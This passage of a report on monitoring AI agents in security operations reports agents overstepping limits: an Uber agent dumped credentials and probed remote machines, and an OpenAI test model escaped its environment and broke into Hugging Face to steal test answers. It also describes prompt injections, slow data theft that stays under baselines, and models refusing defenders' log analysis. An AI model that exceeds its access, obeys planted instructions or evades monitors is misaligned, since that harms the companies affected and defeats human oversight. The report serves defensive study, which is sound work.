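
- ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 attack patterns and sends ambiguous cases to a language model.
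- GuardAgent uses a language model to check behaviour against 47 security policies.
- LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a model that classifies prompts with simple rules.

The table also gives results for AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests only for prompt injection.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks detected (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false positives (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks detected (of 38) | AgentDojo: false positives (of 55) |
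|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

On its own benchmark, ADR had a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. No other detector had a precision above 33%. ADR averaged 18.5 seconds and 2.4 cents per task, about twice GuardAgent's time and cost.

ADR's lead is much smaller on AgentDojo, where ALRPHFS raised as many false positives as ADR and missed six attacks. Part of the difference may be because ADR-Bench favors ADR. Uber derived the benchmark's 42 attacks from a list of 17 techniques, and ADR's second tier consults a collection of attacks that uses the same classification. ADR could also look up source code and company policies, which the other detectors were not designed to do.

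The samples are also small. Twenty-eight out of 42 is compatible with a true recall between about 50% and 80%. Zero false positives in 260 tasks is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%, which would mean roughly 100 false alerts a day at 10,000 daily sessions.

### What the first tier costs in missed attacks

Li and colleagues also ran the benchmark without the first tier, so every task went straight to the more thorough model. Recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, and false positives rose from zero to two. The cost per task rose by 29%, from 2.4 to 3.1 cents, and the average time rose by 52%, to 28.1 seconds.

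The reported scores are consistent with 33 detected attacks out of 41, so one attack seems to be missing from that run. Even so, the system caught about five more attacks without its first tier. The first tier is supposed to miss almost no attacks, but it presumably closed those as harmless. The other misses must come from the second tier.

Removing ADR's first tier improved its F1 score from 0.800 to 0.868. Li and colleagues use F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), to compare detectors.

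On these figures, the first tier saves only a modest amount of money. If a real session cost as much as a benchmark task, 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240 with the first tier and $310 without it. The true saving may be larger, because real sessions can be longer and far more of them are harmless than on the benchmark, where the first tier closed only 41% of tasks by itself. Saving analysts' time may be a better reason to keep it, since two false positives in 260 harmless tasks would become dozens a day at Uber's volume.

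Removing the source code lookup reduced performance the most. Recall fell to 0.571, and the reported scores imply about five false positives. The drop in recall makes sense for attacks that hide in a tool's code, because the tool's description may look harmless.

### Why permission abuse was hard to detect

ADR's recall varied widely by type of attack. It detected all five attempts to bypass security controls and all four attacks meant to disrupt operations. It caught 13 of 19 attacks that tried to gain a foothold or run malicious code, and five of nine that manipulated data or the agent's reasoning. But it detected only one of five cases of permission abuse.

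Permission abuse here means that an attacker exploits a tool with excessive permissions or impersonates another agent. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits the earlier examples in which the agent had permission for every step.

The sensor's data may also be part of the reason. The sample record has fields for the user, the prompt and the tool call, but none for the permission behind the call, who granted it or why. The policy lookup could have filled some of this gap, but removing it left recall almost unchanged, at 0.675. Li and colleagues think this is because most attacks in the benchmark break obvious security rules. To detect less obvious attacks, a SOC would probably have to join ADR's sessions with records of identity grants, such as those in Microsoft Entra.

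ADR would also have missed the Drift theft, which involved no agent session.

### Alerts in production

Uber's analysts classified 34% of the sessions that ADR sent them for review as true positives and 49% as false positives. The remaining 17% were what Uber calls "true positive non-malicious", meaning that ADR had correctly detected attack behaviour but the people behind it were authorised. Most of these sessions came from Uber's own security testers.

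Several differences could explain why the detector had no false positives on the benchmark but many in production. One in seven benchmark tasks is an attack, but real attacks are far rarer, so the same error rate gives a lower precision. The benchmark's harmless tasks were probably also easier than real ones, since Li and colleagues took some from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others. Most false positives in production came from sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of a large codebase.

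The two results also measure different things. On the benchmark, ADR's verdict is either right or wrong. In production, an alert is any session that ADR sends to a person, and Li and colleagues say many of the "false positives" were cautious referrals of complicated sessions. The distinction is fair when judging the model's accuracy, but it makes little difference to the analyst, who has to read the session either way.

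The paper gives these shares without the number of alerts, so the amount of work the queue created is unknown, as is recall in production. Uber ran two planted attacks, and ADR detected both. In one, an internal exercise, the attacker gave an agent a new command tool and got it to download and run malicious code by claiming this was a test. In the other, which resembled the Jira example, an email automatically created a ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's agent opened the ticket, it read local credentials and sent them out. These tests show that ADR can follow an attack through several steps, but two cases are too few to establish how often it does.

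### What Uber found in its agents' sessions

The most common real problem was exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, of someone inadvertently sharing a password or key outside Uber's network. The recipients included AI vendors, model providers and MCP servers, according to *ADR*, the slides for a conference talk by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026). Uber had lost control of these credentials, though they had not necessarily reached criminals.

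Prompt injection was "surprisingly rare", which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model developers' work. They recommend no further action for now. However, Uber may have undercounted the attacks, because it can count only those it notices and a successful injection may leave few signs.

Agents also caused trouble by going beyond their task without an attacker's involvement. In one case, an agent couldn't sign in because a certificate had expired. Instead of asking the user to sign in again, as it should have, it dumped credentials, set off EDR alerts, found SSH keys and began exploring remote development machines. This would look very much like an intruder in an EDR log, but the session record would show that it began with a failed login during ordinary work.

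User approval provided little protection. Hu and colleagues found that many users consistently let their agents run without permission prompts or an isolated environment. Others approved more than 50 actions in one session, which probably left them little time to consider each one.

### Blocking credentials before a prompt is sent

Uber soon had more credential alerts than its analysts could review by hand. The alerts also came so late that the credential had often left the company by the time they appeared, and the team that owned it had to replace it. Faster review would have helped only a little, because the sensor could lag by up to an hour.

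Uber added a check that scans a user's prompt before the agent receives it and blocks the prompt if it appears to contain a credential. The check uses hooks, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025. A hook lets an outside program inspect, change or block data at a set point in the agent's work.

The hook looks for known patterns, since many keys have a fixed prefix or length, and measures entropy, which is roughly how random a string of characters is. A repeated letter has an entropy of zero, ordinary words score low and a random key scores high. The hook doesn't use a language model, and its checks are fast and take little compute, but they would probably miss a password made of ordinary words.

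Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The news article *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?* instead claims that the hook blocked 97.2% of the secrets that were about to leave a laptop. That would be its recall, which Li and colleagues don't report.

The hook succeeds because credentials are easy to recognise, so its precision doesn't show that software could stop agents as accurately in less clear cases. Li and colleagues note that such simple checks fail when an attack depends on what a tool does or what company policy allows. A scan of the user's prompt also can't catch a key that the agent later finds in a file.

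Uber has apparently extended the approach since then. Le Fil IA's *Le framework de sécurité IA d'Uber encadre les agents autonomes* (2026) describes hooks that pause an agent at critical points until a policy check approves its next action. The rules are specific to each agent, because general thresholds had failed for agents with different purposes. Uber can also replay recorded sessions to test a new rule before relying on it. The article is a machine-written summary of a report by the technology site InfoQ, so it is weak evidence for the details. It also includes a reader's objection that companies can't add their own hooks to many of the agents they buy.

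### Employees' prompts as security data

The information that makes ADR useful is also sensitive. A session can contain source code, customer data, credentials and an employee's unfinished ideas. Hu and colleagues report that a significant number of sessions involved personal use, which Uber monitors but doesn't block by default. An employee who asks a work agent for help with a private letter could therefore leave a copy in the security records.

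Uber keeps the records for 13 months and encrypts them in transit. Only security staff have access, and each should have no more access than their job requires. Software removes passwords and keys from the stored sessions where possible. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

These measures mostly govern what happens after collection, reducing the risk that someone misuses the records, but the sensor still copies whole conversations. The archive could also attract attackers, since automatic redaction will miss some credentials and the conversations describe how Uber's systems work. A company that wanted to store less could perhaps keep full sessions for a few weeks and only tool calls after that, though it would lose the instructions it needs to investigate an older incident.

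### Who has checked the results

Eleven of the paper's twelve authors list Uber as an affiliation. They tested their own system on a benchmark they designed, and they adapted and ran the competing detectors themselves. The paper passed review for the industry track of MLSys, a machine learning conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat such experiments.

Outsiders can now reproduce some of the results using Uber's public code repository, *ADR*, which contains the sensor, the benchmark, the detector and instructions for doing so. It leaves out the Explorer and the blocking component, so nobody outside the company can fully test those. The production results are based on private sessions and the judgement of Uber's analysts.

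State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) points out that Uber announced that the system had no false positives on the benchmark but omitted its 67% recall.

The results may already be out of date. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might detect more attacks. But the agents they monitor have also become more capable, and attackers can use better models too. Uber's volume has also grown. The conference slides give more than 200,000 sessions a day, while State of AI quotes a later figure from the chief technology officer of more than 50,000. They may count sessions differently. Both figures are several times the 10,000 a day that Li and colleagues reported, so the analysts' queue may now be quite different.

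## Recognising agents by their behaviour: three detectors

Uber's system works because the company can read the session files of the agents it monitors. Many SOCs have less data. They may not know that an agent is running on a laptop, or they may have a log of its tool calls without the conversation that led to them. Agent Detector looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. TraceAegis looks for abnormal sequences of tool calls by a known agent. Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics compares a session with the past behaviour of the user or agent involved.

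### Agent Detector and the problem of behavioural twins

A developer can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python. Because the agent needs no installer, a software inventory lists only Python. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an open-source detector for such home-made agents and for commercial ones that staff install without approval. It scans a computer once an hour, using information that Windows already keeps about programs, connections and settings, and doesn't read prompts or conversations. If it finds an unapproved agent, it writes an event for the SIEM and shows the user a notice to acknowledge, but it never blocks anything.

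AI agents keep a connection to a remote service and run commands through a shell (the program that executes typed commands). Ordinary developer tools do this too, so a detector that looks for this behaviour can also flag them. The command "npm install", for example, downloads software packages and runs their installation scripts through a shell.

Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity. Behaviour here includes the processes a program starts and the timing of its connections, while identity means the names of the software and of the services it contacts. For example, pointing an agent script at a package index instead of a language model turns it into a harmless twin of the original. A detector that uses only behaviour has to classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alert on the twin.

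Canale and Soulis admit that this argument is trivial, and it doesn't rule out a detector that uses finer behaviour, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its reply. Still, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *ProvAgent* about ordinary system logs, where detectors that ignore a program's identity confuse routine administration with attacks.

Agent Detector's main rule requires a program to be in contact with a known model service and to have started a shell or script interpreter, directly or through a child process. Either condition alone could match a program that isn't an agent, such as a chat client that contacts a model service or a build tool that starts a shell.

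The difficult part is recognising the model service, because Windows lists the address at the other end of a connection but not the service's name. Anthropic publishes an address range for its API, so the address is enough to identify it. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the detector checks the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of recently looked-up names and their addresses, against a catalogue of 184 model-service entries.

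### What the controlled test found

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. Most of the agents contacted real model services with an invalid key and kept a shell open. The harmless programs included three behavioural twins and five common developer tasks. A program counts as flagged in the table if the detector flagged it in most runs.

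| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a connection on the standard encrypted web port and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with such a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The name check was bound to fail because the synthetic agents had no product names. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer.

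Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. They also scored it on the same cases they had used to correct it. One early version had flagged a harmless script, and another had missed every agent whose provider used a shared network. Even on new cases, a score of 12 out of 12 would be compatible with a true recall of about 74%. In a second set of runs, with administrator rights, the detector caught 11 of the 12.

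### What an hourly scan misses

In the test, the detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but in normal use it scans once an hour. The delay matters because names soon expire from the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis ran agents that each held one connection open to a provider on a shared network, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. The agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector recognised the connection in only 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds.

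If such an agent works for an hour on one connection, a scan at a random moment has at most an 8% chance of falling within those first five minutes. For OpenAI, whose entries last no more than a minute, the chance is under 2%. The chance rises if another program on the computer looks up the same name.

Agents that contact Anthropic are easier to find. One test agent repeatedly opened and closed its connection, and the detector found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. At that rate, if scans are independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of finding an agent in constant use, and two would have about a 60% chance.

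The detector missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. A SOC could catch the five-second agent with continuous logging. Microsoft's Sysmon tool can record which domain names each program looks up, so a SIEM rule could alert when a program looks up a model provider's domain and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this but haven't tested it, and continuous logging would produce far more log data than an hourly scan.

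The detector also hasn't been run across a company, so its false positive rate in practice is unknown. A correct finding shows only that someone is using an unapproved agent, which is a policy matter until there is evidence of harm. Over time, the findings form a record of when each employee works with an agent, so a company has to decide who may search it and how long to keep it.

### How TraceAegis profiles an agent's tool calls

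A company that knows about an agent still has to tell whether it is behaving normally. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with records from a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway logs each tool's input, output and place in the sequence. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company often can't get for an agent it has bought. The records can still be sensitive, because tool inputs may contain much of what the user typed.

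One of the test agents helps a clinic direct patients to the right department. It calls one tool for a list of valid symptoms and another that recommends departments, and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch those checklists in either order. If a detector memorised whole sequences, it would treat an unfamiliar order as suspicious. TraceAegis avoids this by breaking the sequences up:

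1. It collects normal sequences and sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which the agent uses them. The symptom list goes on the first level, the recommendation on the second, and all the department checklists on the third.
2. It splits each sequence into short paths that run down through the levels. The example gives one path that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry.
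3. A language model writes down the conditions for each path, such as knee pain for orthopaedics. It then merges the conditions of matching paths, so that knee pain and arm pain both lead there.
4. When a new sequence arrives, TraceAegis checks whether it has seen each path before. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions hold.

TraceAegis flags the sequence if the agent fetches a checklist before it asks for a recommendation, because the steps are out of order. It also flags the sequence if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, because the conditions don't match even though the order is normal.

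An attacker could exploit two weaknesses in TraceAegis. It never discards a relationship it has learned between tools, so an attack in the training data would remain part of the profile. Its check on conditions is also lenient, because two sets of conditions match if they share one similar item, and an empty value matches anything. This should prevent alerts over harmless differences in wording, but a request that mixes one familiar symptom with something unrelated could pass.

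### Results for TraceAegis

Liu and colleagues built a dataset for the clinic agent and for an agent that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences for each. Half of the abnormal sequences were unfamiliar and malicious. The other half followed a familiar path with the wrong content, such as a request for an audit service that went to the equipment division. The researchers compared TraceAegis with general language models on their own. The table shows the two models that performed best with TraceAegis.

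| Method | Clinic: precision | Clinic: recall | Purchasing: precision | Purchasing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96.7% | 96.3% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 97.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 92.7% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

TraceAegis mainly improved recall, while precision fell slightly in three of the four comparisons. The biggest improvement was on purchase requests with the wrong content, where GPT-OSS-120B detected 13 of 150 by itself and 130 with TraceAegis.

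The precision figures would be much lower in a SOC. The reported scores are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences, in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged between 3% and 8% of the normal ones. In a week with 10,000 sessions and 20 attacks, as in the example from the first section, it would raise roughly 330 to 770 false alerts and 19 correct ones, a precision of about 5% at best.

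Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In an authorised exercise, the company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before finishing its checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the agent's sequences. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal sequences it flagged in this exercise, so the result gives little indication of how much work it would create for analysts.

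The agents in all these tests followed a mostly fixed workflow, which suits TraceAegis. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756. A coding agent that searches, edits and tests in whatever order the problem requires may not have stable levels to learn, so I expect TraceAegis to do worse on it. The agent may also run commands on its own machine that never reach the gateway.

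### Why Exabeam looks at sessions

Exabeam sells a SIEM along with user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). UEBA builds baselines for people and devices and is a standard way to look for insider threats. According to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*, Exabeam first applied UEBA to agents in September 2025, through Google's Gemini Enterprise. It expanded the product in January 2026.

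*Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) explains that the company analyses sessions because misuse may be visible only in the whole chain of an agent's steps. Each step may look routine, as in Uber's Jira example, in which case rules that examine one event at a time would have nothing to flag.

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, describes a system that combines signals that are normally weak on their own, such as a sudden rise in the amount of text a model processes or the first use of a tool. If several such detections occur close together and their combined risk passes a threshold, the system groups them into a case with a timeline. The white paper doesn't specify how much each detection adds to the combined risk.

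It is less clear how far the January product used an agent's own history. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a February feature brief with the same title, says the product looks for risky actions "instead of profiling individual agents" and puts its detections in users' timelines. Chelmo lists five detections, all for violations of an AI platform's safety rules. Three look for a first violation by a user, including the first in a department or organisation. So the early version seems to have monitored people who use agents more than the agents themselves. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Exabeam had added behaviour profiles for users and their agents, covering requests, tool calls and outbound activity.

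The white paper describes several things the system still can't do. A baseline usually takes about 14 days to form, so an agent that exists for only a few hours never gets one. If an agent uses an API key for one system and a service account for another, it appears as two separate actors, and Exabeam is still working on ways to connect them. Exabeam also has yet to build some of the detections in the white paper's example of a compromised code-review agent.

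Exabeam gives no precision, recall or alert numbers in any of these documents. The feature brief quotes the security chief of First Financial Bank, who praises the product but offers no measurements. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026) repeats the company's claims without testing them. The argument for sessions is sensible, and Uber's results give it some support, but the only evidence for Exabeam's product is the company's description of it.

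### A baseline and what happens when the work changes

Suppose the sales agent reads an average of 400 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. (The standard deviation measures how much the daily number usually varies.) The SOC gives each day a deviation score:

score = (records read that day − average) / standard deviation

The score is 2 if the agent reads 500 records and 72 if it reads 4,000. The SOC has set the system to alert at 3 or above. The baseline covers the previous 14 days.

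The company then gives the agent a second task, account reviews, and the agent starts to read 2,000 records a day. The first day's score is 32, so the system raises an alert. The next day, the baseline includes that day, which increases both the average and the standard deviation, so the score falls to 3.6. On the third day the score is about 2.4, and the alerts stop.

This is convenient if the change was legitimate, but someone who stole the agent's token and copied 2,000 records a day would also stop triggering alerts after two days. Graewer's address rule for Sentinel had a similar problem, since it reported a new address for only one day.

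A patient thief could avoid alerts altogether. If the number of records grew smoothly by 5% a day, it would reach 2,000 after 33 days without ever scoring 3. A longer baseline adapts more slowly and would catch this:

| Change in daily reads | 14-day baseline | 90-day baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from 400 to 2,000 | Alerts on the first two days | Alerts on the first nine days |
| Growth of 5% a day | No alerts | First alert on about day eight |

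*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that monitoring systems keep both a 24-hour and a 90-day baseline and treat a large gap between them as a warning. It is an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body and has no status as a standard. It also uses a different score, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen while the baseline formed. If the most records the sales agent read during that period was 520, reads of 520 and 4,000 records would get the same score for volume. A SOC using this scale would also need to keep the actual numbers.

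Sharif's score also combines volume with the type of event, the choice of tool and a comparison with similar agents. He leaves the weights to whoever builds the system. With equal weights, a day with 4,000 reads could get the maximum for volume and for the comparison with similar agents, but zero for event type and tool choice. The total would be 0.5, which might not be enough for an alert. A separate limit on volume would flag that day whatever its total score.

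Switching an agent to a new model can disrupt its baseline even if its task stays the same. If the old model fetched one record per tool call and the new one fetched 50, the agent would make eight calls a day instead of 400 to read the same 400 records. The amount of data an agent reads is therefore usually a better baseline than the number of steps it takes.

Sharif would require a signed record of every deployment change, including a new model version, so that a SOC could tell planned changes from unexplained ones. This helps, but a planned update can still contain malicious code. After an update, a SOC could keep the old baseline for reference, start a new one, and set a fixed daily limit for the agent until the new baseline is ready. If the company changed models every month and each baseline took 14 days, the temporary limit would apply almost half the time.

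### Whether insider-threat methods are enough

Splunk, which also sells a SIEM, argues that security teams already have most of what they need. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, Sharad calls an agent "a new entity type, not a new paradigm". He thinks the usual method of collecting data, learning what is normal and looking for deviations still works. The harder problem is getting records of what agents do. His post advertises Splunk's training sessions, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest.

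They also disagree less than their marketing suggests. Chelmo mostly criticises SIEM rules that examine single events or short periods, while Sharad defends behavioural analytics that can also use sequences. Exabeam says in its white paper that its existing UEBA works without modification on an agent that has its own user identity. Sharad accepts that agents may not fit existing baselines. A SOC that judges an agent by human standards may get many false alerts, and one that treats it as ordinary automation may miss real anomalies. So both companies would give a long-running agent with one identity its own baseline and apply familiar methods to it.

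The Drift theft supports Splunk's position. The attacker used new addresses and copied unusual amounts of data, both of which insider-threat software already looks for. Agent Detector's failures support Sharad's point about records. It lost track of agents because a name had left the cache or a process had ended, and a better model of agent behaviour wouldn't recover that information. The same is true when Exabeam counts one agent as several actors because the agent uses several credentials.

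TraceAegis, however, provides the best evidence that agents need some checks of their own. When the purchasing agent sends a request to the wrong division, the volume, tools and order can all look normal. Ordinary UEBA would probably miss this because it doesn't check whether the content of a request fits the tool that receives it. In the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, removing the rules about conditions lowered F1 from 0.965 to 0.908. The drop is modest, but it supports having such checks. Prompt injection is another reason for them, since a baseline of human behaviour contains nothing comparable.

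Short-lived agents are a problem for both companies because they have no history to compare against. Exabeam falls back on rules that don't need a baseline. A SOC could also build one baseline for all agents that share a template, or use Sharif's groups of similar agents. Entra's "blueprintId" field would make the template approach possible. A shared baseline should work for 500 copies of an invoice agent, but less well for a general assistant that does something different for each employee.

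Exabeam's "first-time" detections could also raise many false alarms when applied to agents. Exabeam argues in its white paper that fixed rules fail because two runs of the same workflow can produce completely different sequences of actions. If so, harmless agents will often do things for the first time. Breaking sequences into smaller parts, as TraceAegis does, might reduce these alerts, but only for agents with a fairly regular workflow.

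On current evidence, I think Splunk is right about the general method, and Exabeam is right that agents need some additional detections. Neither company offers a direct comparison. A useful test would run standard UEBA and an agent-specific system on the same month of logs, with planted attacks, and report how many attacks each caught and how many false alerts each raised.

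## The Hugging Face intrusion: correlating actions, credentials and infrastructure data

The detectors above monitor agents that run on a company's own computers or send their tool calls through its gateway. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to detect an agent that someone else was running. OpenAI was testing how well models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with their usual refusals reduced, when they escaped the test environment and apparently broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face had to work from its own records of machines, credentials and network traffic.

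### The attack and its dates

The company first described the intrusion on 16 July, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A technical timeline followed on 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In outline, the attack went like this:

1. The agent took over a third party's code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and used it as a base.
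2. It gave Hugging Face a dataset with a malicious configuration. The worker, a program that processes datasets, disclosed some of its own files and later ran the agent's code.
3. The agent took control of the machine under the worker and collected credentials.
4. With those credentials it reached other clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together), the internal network and the source code.

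Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, just under 108 hours. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to the test.

Hugging Face could not have noticed all of this, because the attack began on other companies' systems. According to a passage from the timeline quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face. That fits a Reuters report, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, that the attacks on the company started on 11 July.

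The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the intrusion was detected "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent's last action on Monday 13 July came after the security team had cut its network access, so the team probably recognised the intrusion before 14:14 UTC that day. If the agent got in on Saturday 11 July, the team took between one and a half and two and a half days to respond. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives 16 July as the date of containment, but that is the date of the disclosure, three days after the last recorded action.

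### The alert that didn't reach anyone

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to triage security telemetry and separate possible signs of an attack from everyday noise. It then correlates the remaining signals, and Hugging Face credits this correlation with flagging the compromise. Uber's detector also first filters with a language model, but it reads agents' conversations, which Hugging Face didn't have.

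The disclosure gives no precision, recall or alert numbers for this system. The system detected one attack, which is encouraging but not enough to estimate how many attacks it would miss.

Hugging Face didn't respond quickly to the intrusion. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that the correlation engine detected the attack but failed to get the operators' attention, and Tech Trenches reads the timeline the same way. By contrast, noze writes that the company lacked correlation, but it also blames alerts whose severity stayed too low, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. Hugging Face's repairs point to the same problem. The worst of the intrusion happened on a Saturday evening, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

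There had been earlier signs. Kaspersky, which sells security software, says that Hugging Face's defences blocked many forged requests over several days but that nobody followed them up. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes on the SANS site that the agent's early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

A public website receives hostile requests all the time, so an alert for each blocked one would be useless. Kaspersky suggests raising the severity as failures accumulate. Legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of failed logins in ten minutes across four systems, for example. This rule would suit the Hugging Face attacker, since Fortune (2026) reports that most of its 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face emphasises, however, that thousands of failures hid the few actions that worked. Counting failures could alert a SOC to an attack, but analysts would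 still have to find the successful actions to know which credentials to revoke.

The pace made that difficult. By noze's count, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. (The daily figures in noze's count add up to 17,613, the exact total in the interactive replay of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.) At one minute per action, an analyst would have needed 128 hours to review that day's actions.

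Hugging Face had signals from several systems, and its problem was getting them to a person as one urgent incident. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* instead concludes that the main problem was too little visibility into what agents do, which may be true of OpenAI.

### How Hugging Face contained the intrusion

The security team cut off the agent's access, closed the weaknesses in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agent had touched. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. According to noze, the team blocked containers, which are isolated packages for running programs, from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to machines.

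The precautionary replacements were sensible because an intruder can obtain more than a log entry shows. Kaspersky notes that one stored object in a cluster contained 136 keys. The log might record access to that object as a single read, even though the company would then have to replace all 136 credentials.

Lee adds that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agent had scattered code from its test across the machines, and responders couldn't tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a machine takes it out of service temporarily, but nobody has to decide which files are dangerous.

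At least the credentials have some outside confirmation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts from OpenAI's conference talk that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### Rebuilding the timeline

During the response, the team retrieved some of the agent's logs from the third-party sandbox. The logs contained commands and the answers the agent had submitted to its test. Hugging Face matched them with its own records from the dataset workers and its API, and grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity.

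Few victims get this kind of evidence. If the attacker had deleted the sandbox, or worked from a machine the defenders couldn't reach, only the platform's own records would have been left. The reconstruction is therefore probably more complete than one a SOC could expect to build from its own logs.

Language-model agents did most of the log analysis. They built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure doesn't include how often the agents made mistakes.

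Hugging Face's team first tried commercial models on the log, but they refused because it was full of attack commands. Tech Trenches and noze identify those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. Tech Trenches objects that this is easy advice for a company whose business is hosting models and that already owns the hardware.

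The agent had compressed and scrambled much of its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, noze reports. The team found the rest after reproducing the agent's encoding. If the team had replaced only the secrets from the simple search, the other three quarters would have stayed valid.

A model that reads an attacker's logs is exposed to prompt injection, as Uber's detector is. Tech Trenches describes a 2025 malware sample containing a message that told any AI analyst to report the file as clean. The security company Check Point tested the sample on two models, and both ignored the message. Cloudflare later tested the technique on seven models and found that subtle deception worked, but more than a thousand planted comments made some models suspicious. Nothing in Hugging Face's accounts suggests that the agent tried this. But Lee says the agent's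 logs were full of monologues and invented material, which could mislead a model unintentionally.

Outside evidence supports part of the timeline. The agent stored its files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and a security vendor found two of these repositories through its monitoring. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article about the discovery, reports that they held 544 objects and that the vendor retrieved 510. The upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, the period in which Hugging Face says the agent took over its clusters. The uploads cover less than nine of the 108 hours, and most of the remaining detail depends on Hugging Face's own account.

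### Actions, credentials and traces side by side

The table sorts the events at each stage into the three kinds of record a SOC would need to correlate. The published accounts document the entries in plain text but don't describe the records in italics, which a SOC would have to collect. The upload times come from SC Media, and the other clock times come from noze.

| Stage | Action logged | Credential or permission used | Infrastructure or network trace |
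|---|---|---|---|
| Outside base, 9 July | Commands on a third party's sandbox, which Hugging Face recovered later | Administrator rights on that sandbox | *The sandbox's outgoing traffic, which only its provider could log* |
| Entry through a dataset | Worker processes a dataset with a malicious configuration | The worker's access to its own files; *the account that supplied the dataset* | Blocked requests to addresses outside the permitted list |
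| Code on the worker | Worker runs the agent's code; *the programs it starts* | The worker's service account and stored secrets | Outgoing traffic to public web services |
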